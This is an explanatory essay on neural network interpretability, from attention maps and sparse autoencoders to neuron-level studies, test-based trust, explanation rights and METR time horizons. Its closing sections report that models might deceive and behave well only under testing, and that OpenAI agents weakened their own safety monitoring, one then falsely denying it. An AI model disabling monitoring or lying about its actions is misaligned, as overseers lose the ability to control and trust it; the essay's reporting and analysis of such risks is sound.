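Das and colleagues compared the networks' attention with people's. They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a blurred picture, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. They then divided each picture into a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the 196 cells by attention for both people and networks, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

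| Compared with a person's map | All pictures | Without pictures where people favoured the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.62 | not reported |
| Map of where people look when given no question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| More accurate network (its best map) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Less accurate network | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The second row comes from a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely. It beats both networks without using the question, largely because people tend to look at the middle. When Das and colleagues removed the pictures where people's attention favoured the centre, the more accurate network beat the program but agreed only slightly with people.

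A low correlation does not show that a network used the wrong evidence, because there may be several good places to look. An attention map also shows only how much weight a region got, not what the network did with it. Das and colleagues tested the human maps by showing a second group of people only the sharpened regions. That group got 78.7 per cent of answers right, almost as many as with the whole picture. Das and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on the networks. For the drapes, that test would be to cover the bed and see whether the answer changes.

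### From neurons to traced computations

Interventions of that kind became central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through the internal parts and steps that produce it. Early researchers in the field moved from studying single neurons to studying *circuits*, small groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. They soon found neurons like Yosinski's dog-and-flower one. The best-known example, in Inception-V1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is "not a natural unit for human understanding".

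The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to handle three concepts. A cat produces the responses (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a boat (0.7, 0.7). Anyone reading the neurons one at a time would take a boat for a mixture of cat and car. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a longer list of patterns and rewrites the activity as a combination of a few of them. Its training minimises

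error in the rewritten activity + λ × total strength of the patterns used

which has the same form as Rudin's formula for rule lists, with λ again as the price of complexity. Describing the boat as cat plus car uses a total strength of 1.4. Describing it as one "boat" pattern uses about 1, so the training favours the boat.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The word "Dallas" activated patterns associated with Texas, and "capital" separately activated patterns that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these activated patterns that favour the word "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also bypassed Texas, so the model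 combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas patterns and replaced them with the California patterns from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This answers Rudin better than any picture could, because someone who thought the Texas patterns were incidental would not have predicted the change. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also traced the steps in a stand-in network that imitates the original imperfectly, and their interventions check only some of those steps.

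### A dead fish

Also in March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better than classifiers built from the autoencoders' patterns, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The team shifted effort away from the method. A correct explanation of the model could still make a poor detector, but the result removed one of the more convincing ways to show that the autoencoders had found the right patterns.

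A more basic doubt is whether the patterns reflect anything a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on intervention yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This may be because a random network passes on much of the structure already present in text and photographs, as the edge detector does.

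Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, testing 10,000 regions produces about ten false positives. Bornstein had inferred from the shared troubles of brain scanning and network research that the obstacle might lie in intelligence itself. The salmon study suggests that the obstacle may instead be faulty statistics, since a dead fish has no intelligence to study.

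Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the data could single out one explanation even in principle. This is Rudin's objection in statistical terms. If several explanations predict the same results for every available experiment, more careful testing cannot show which is correct.

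### The return to single neurons

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern networks can be interpreted as they are. He had helped to make the original case for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector in Inception-V1 that fed into a set of dog neurons, which they took as a sign that the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron retrieves it. Inception-V1's last layer was indeed hard to interpret, but he blames the network's design. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change to the network's size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

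Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative responses are counted separately. About 7 per cent more have two related jobs. He notes that these figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with an offshoot, but someone who knew only the first and last stages might count two. An inventive observer could also find a connection between almost any two inputs and count them as one job.

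So it matters whether the descriptions predict anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would make the neuron fire, though the comparison was with random text, most of which would be unrelated to the neuron. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong responses with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In a version of Yosinski's experiment that produced readable sentences instead of static, a model also used the descriptions to write passages that excited neurons more than anything in ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text.

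Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reach a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests practical uses of neurons. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. As detectors of harmful text, they usually did worse than classifiers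 trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found for sparse autoencoders.

Being able to read individual neurons does not, however, make the whole network readable. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of responses at each step raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent within the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. Caruana's hospital model, with its 4,000 plots, had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

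### Newton or Darwin?

Massimo Pigliucci told Bornstein that understanding, if it came, might resemble evolutionary biology more than physics. Ten years later, the field's daily work does look like natural history. Researchers publish atlases of neurons, track how they develop during training, and explain a network's answers one at a time. Cammarata says much of his essay argues for treating each neuron and circuit differently, according to its role and its place in the network, and he is wary of summarizing them with a single score.

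In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin use methods from theoretical physics to calculate how networks behave, and find that the ratio of a network's depth to its width controls much of that behavior. Such a theory can help an engineer choose the shape of a network, but it does not predict that the 151st neuron of the fifth layer will respond to faces, because that depends on the photographs in the training set. Bornstein was asking how a particular network reaches its answers, and Pigliucci's forecast holds up well for that question.

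The forecast still allows for a general theory, though. *On the Origin of Species* has one in natural selection, which explains how organisms came to be as they are without predicting which organisms there will be. Cammarata's proposal that neurons grow by adding offshoots to what they already detect is a modest candidate for such a theory, since it would explain why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron by giving the neuron's history. So far, the proposal rests mostly on neurons that he and his colleagues have watched.

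## Are good test results enough to trust an opaque model?

Most people who use a neural network rely on tests and will never look at its neurons. Engineers hold back part of the data from training, then count the trained network's mistakes on it. In the Nautilus essay, Zachary Lipton speaks for this approach with the phrase "place faith in empirical success", but his own writing from 2015 and 2016 is more cautious about test results.

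### What a test score leaves out

Lipton argues in his 2016 paper that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But people often care about things the test score does not measure. A hiring program should choose productive workers while also being ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to express ethics as a number that training can maximise. The cases a model is used on may also differ from those it was tested on, a problem called distribution shift, which Lipton illustrates with Caruana's asthma patients.

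Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when the test doesn't match the real task. He complains that they rarely say which kind would help. He distinguishes four kinds, and the table applies them to three models. "Engineered" inputs are those analysts compute from the raw data, such as adjusted word counts.

| What a person can understand | Linear model, 20 plain inputs | Linear model, thousands of engineered inputs | Deep network |
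|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, by working through every calculation in reasonable time | Yes | No | No |
| Each part: every input, weight and calculation | Yes | No | Often the inputs, not the weights |
| The training method, well enough to prove that it settles on one solution | Yes | Yes | No |
| An explanation made afterwards, such as a picture or a similar case | Possible | Possible | Often easier, because the network learns features that people can picture or name |

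Lipton therefore denies that linear models are always easier to understand than networks. By the first standard, a large linear model "may be just as opaque", and so may a long list of rules. Caruana's model with 4,000 plots meets the second standard but not the first. People meet none of the first three standards and can only explain themselves afterwards. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination.

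Even a weight that looks easy to interpret can mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model's inputs include age or other signs of vulnerability. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk, from 20 to 10 per cent for older people and from 4 to 2 per cent for younger ones. If 80 of 100 older people and 20 of 100 younger people take it, 8.4 per cent of the vaccinated catch flu, against 7.2 per cent of the unvaccinated. A model without age as an input would give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful.

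### Bornstein's portrait of Lipton

Bornstein takes his quotations from *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the data-science site KDnuggets. The phrase about faith appears in neither the current version of the post nor the June 2016 version of the paper. The post does contain the second quotation, about models that learn "from a greater number of features than any human could consciously account for", with slightly different words before it. But that sentence is about linear models, and Lipton's point is that they can also become too complex to explain briefly.

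Bornstein may have read an earlier version of the post, which could explain both differences. KDnuggets has changed the page at least once, to add a note about the later paper. No earlier copy has been found, so it would be unfair to conclude that he misquoted Lipton. But the current post ends by calling the desire for interpretability "often sincere and often justified", which is hard to reconcile with the essay's portrayal of Lipton.

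The portrait does have some basis. Lipton warns in his paper that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with improving health care, and that people should not give up accuracy merely to satisfy a prejudice against new methods. Another of his posts, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015), is closer to the missing phrase. In it, Lipton asks why methods without mathematical guarantees do so well. One reason is that a guarantee usually promises a result close to the best in some class of models, which is little use if the whole class is weak. A perfectly reliable spell-checker may still be a worse editor than an unreliable human. With large datasets, engineers can measure typical performance directly. But the post is about replacing proofs with experiments, and a model without a proof can still be readable.

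Two years later, Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) criticised both sides. Researchers who wanted interpretable models kept saying that doctors would refuse to use a black box, but few had asked doctors what they wanted. Detractors replied that people cannot explain their own decisions either. Lipton thought this went against common sense, because everyone at the symposium he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. An explanation like that draws on knowledge of how the world works, which a linear model lacks even if its weights are easy to read.

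### The right to an explanation

It doesn't help someone refused credit by a computer much to hear that the model is 95 per cent accurate. They want to know whether their case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong and how to object. Lipton complained in a later version of the 2016 paper that almost no research on interpretability dealt with contesting a decision.

The European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation four months before Bornstein's essay, which still described the law's "right to explanation" as a recent proposal. The regulation has applied since May 2018. Its binding articles do not contain the phrase "right to explanation". They entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether that included an explanation of an individual decision.

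The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different.

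A company can rerun an opaque model with a customer's monthly income raised by €200 and find that the answer changes. It doesn't need to understand the model's weights to do this. The customer then has a claim that someone can check, which may be all they need to object. The claim doesn't show that income was a sensible thing to consider, or what the model would do with another customer.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower right in Article 86. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

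### Testing a network like a drug

Lipton presented his 2017 paper at a symposium during the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list Caruana and Jason Yosinski among the five organisers. The programme included a moderated debate with Caruana, Patrice Simard and Yann LeCun, who was then director of AI research at Facebook (NeurIPS, 2017).

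According to accounts written soon after the debate, LeCun argued that testing is what counts in the end, as it does with drugs. Researchers test a drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana answered with the example of the pneumonia patients, saying that people can find some faults in a test only when they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

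LeCun made a similar argument that month in a dispute about theory. After a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, the working device had almost always come before the theory.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it supports Caruana more than LeCun seems to have recognised. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic pneumonia patients die when they get intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home (both figures are invented). A network that predicts 5 per cent will match the hospital's records, however many of them the engineers hold back for testing. If the hospital then uses the network to send these patients home, four times as many will die. A drug trial avoids this mistake because researchers give the drug to some patients and compare them with others. The equivalent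 would be a trial in which doctors used the network to decide who went home, which the pneumonia researchers had considered unethical. LeCun is right that a good enough test would reveal the fault, but patients would die in the process, whereas Caruana's doctors found the fault by reading a rule.

Later that month David Bau, in *In Code We Trust?* (2017), gave two reasons why tests cannot be enough. The first is that they can never cover every possible input. A system with 1,000 bits of input has 2^1000 possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is true, but testers can estimate a failure rate from a random sample. If a network handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, its tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million, the tester needs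 about three million cases, which is a problem mainly when failures are rare and catastrophic.

Bau's second reason is better. The 3,000 successes show only how the model handles cases like those in the sample, and next year's cases may be different. People change their laws, businesses and technology, and adversaries look for ways to beat any new system. Bau wanted networks to follow rules that people could understand, so that people could anticipate what a network would do in untested situations.

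### The circuit that passed its test

In his own reply to Lipton, Bornstein uses the example of an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at Sussex. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. He wanted a 10-by-10 corner of cells to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock for timing the tones, and many people thought the task impossible.

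A string of 1,800 ones and zeros described each possible wiring. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and scored the circuit, in essence, by

the difference between its average output at 1 kHz and its average output at 10 kHz

The program kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from the current population, favouring parents with high scores and making two or three random changes to each new string. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

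To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit performed worse when he fixed certain cells that had no wired path to the output. Bornstein writes that Thompson learned the circuit was exploiting electromagnetic interference. But the paper gives electromagnetic coupling as only one possible cause and interaction through the power supply as another.

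Bornstein also says that the circuit "failed completely" when Thompson copied it to other components or changed the temperature. Thompson reported less severe failures. When he moved the design to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked throughout the temperature range in which it had evolved, a span of about 10°C, and deteriorated outside it.

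The corrected story still illustrates distribution shift well, since the circuit depended on conditions Thompson had not meant to include in the task. But it supports Lipton, as Bornstein portrays him, better than it supports Bornstein, because the circuit recovered through more trial and error in the new place while its workings remained partly unexplained. Thompson and Layzell later made robustness the aim of the evolution in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). This remedy depends on knowing which conditions to vary. An engineer who has thought of temperature can test a circuit in the heat, but the asthma rule was dangerous because nobody had anticipated it.

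### Arora's two limits

Sanjeev Arora gave Bornstein two reasons why machines might hit a hard limit if people could not understand them. His first was that in tasks made up of many decisions, such as playing Go or driving a car, a network cannot efficiently learn which decision caused a bad result.

Go was already an awkward example when the essay appeared, because Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol five months earlier, in March 2016. A game gives only one result for a hundred or more moves, but over millions of games the good moves turn up more often in wins, so a network can learn from results alone. Arora's word "efficiently" is still partly justified, because no human player needs millions of games.

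By 2026 this approach had gone well beyond games. The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a program or person can check. A day's programming involves many decisions, so Arora's first limit was not a hard limit on what opaque networks could do.

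The second limit Arora described was in carrying knowledge from one setting to another. He said a network trained on formal text such as Wikipedia could fail completely on Twitter. Developers have since avoided this particular problem by training language models on both kinds of text. That is closer to Thompson's extra generations than to the human flexibility Arora had in mind, because the new setting has become part of the training. It works for any setting that developers can foresee and collect data from.

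A model with a long time horizon can also be unreliable. If a model with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to go wrong at any moment, it would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of failing in each hour of work. To be 99 per cent sure of success, its user would have to keep to tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Real failures are surely less evenly spread, which makes it harder to tell in advance which tasks are safe. Arora's practical worry about repair still holds here, even though his prediction about capability does not. A data scientist who attended the 2017 conference argued in *My NIPS write up* that the debaters had overlooked a related problem: researchers who do not understand today's methods will find it harder to improve on them.

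### Vouching for a model in 2026

Good test results are even weaker evidence if a model can behave well only while someone is testing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that a model might learn in training to deceive people, and that its behaviour alone would then be poor evidence of what it was going to do. He wanted something like a brain scan for models and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027. His company sells these models and has invested heavily in such research, so he is not a neutral judge of its promise. Other researchers remained doubtful. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

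In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A safety case that depends on what models cannot do gets weaker as they improve, and METR found in November that time horizons, a measure of how long a task models can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

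The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. This is close to the situation Arora described. OpenAI can retrain the agents and repeat the test, but if it does not know why they weakened the monitoring, it cannot tell which other instructions they might misread in the same way.
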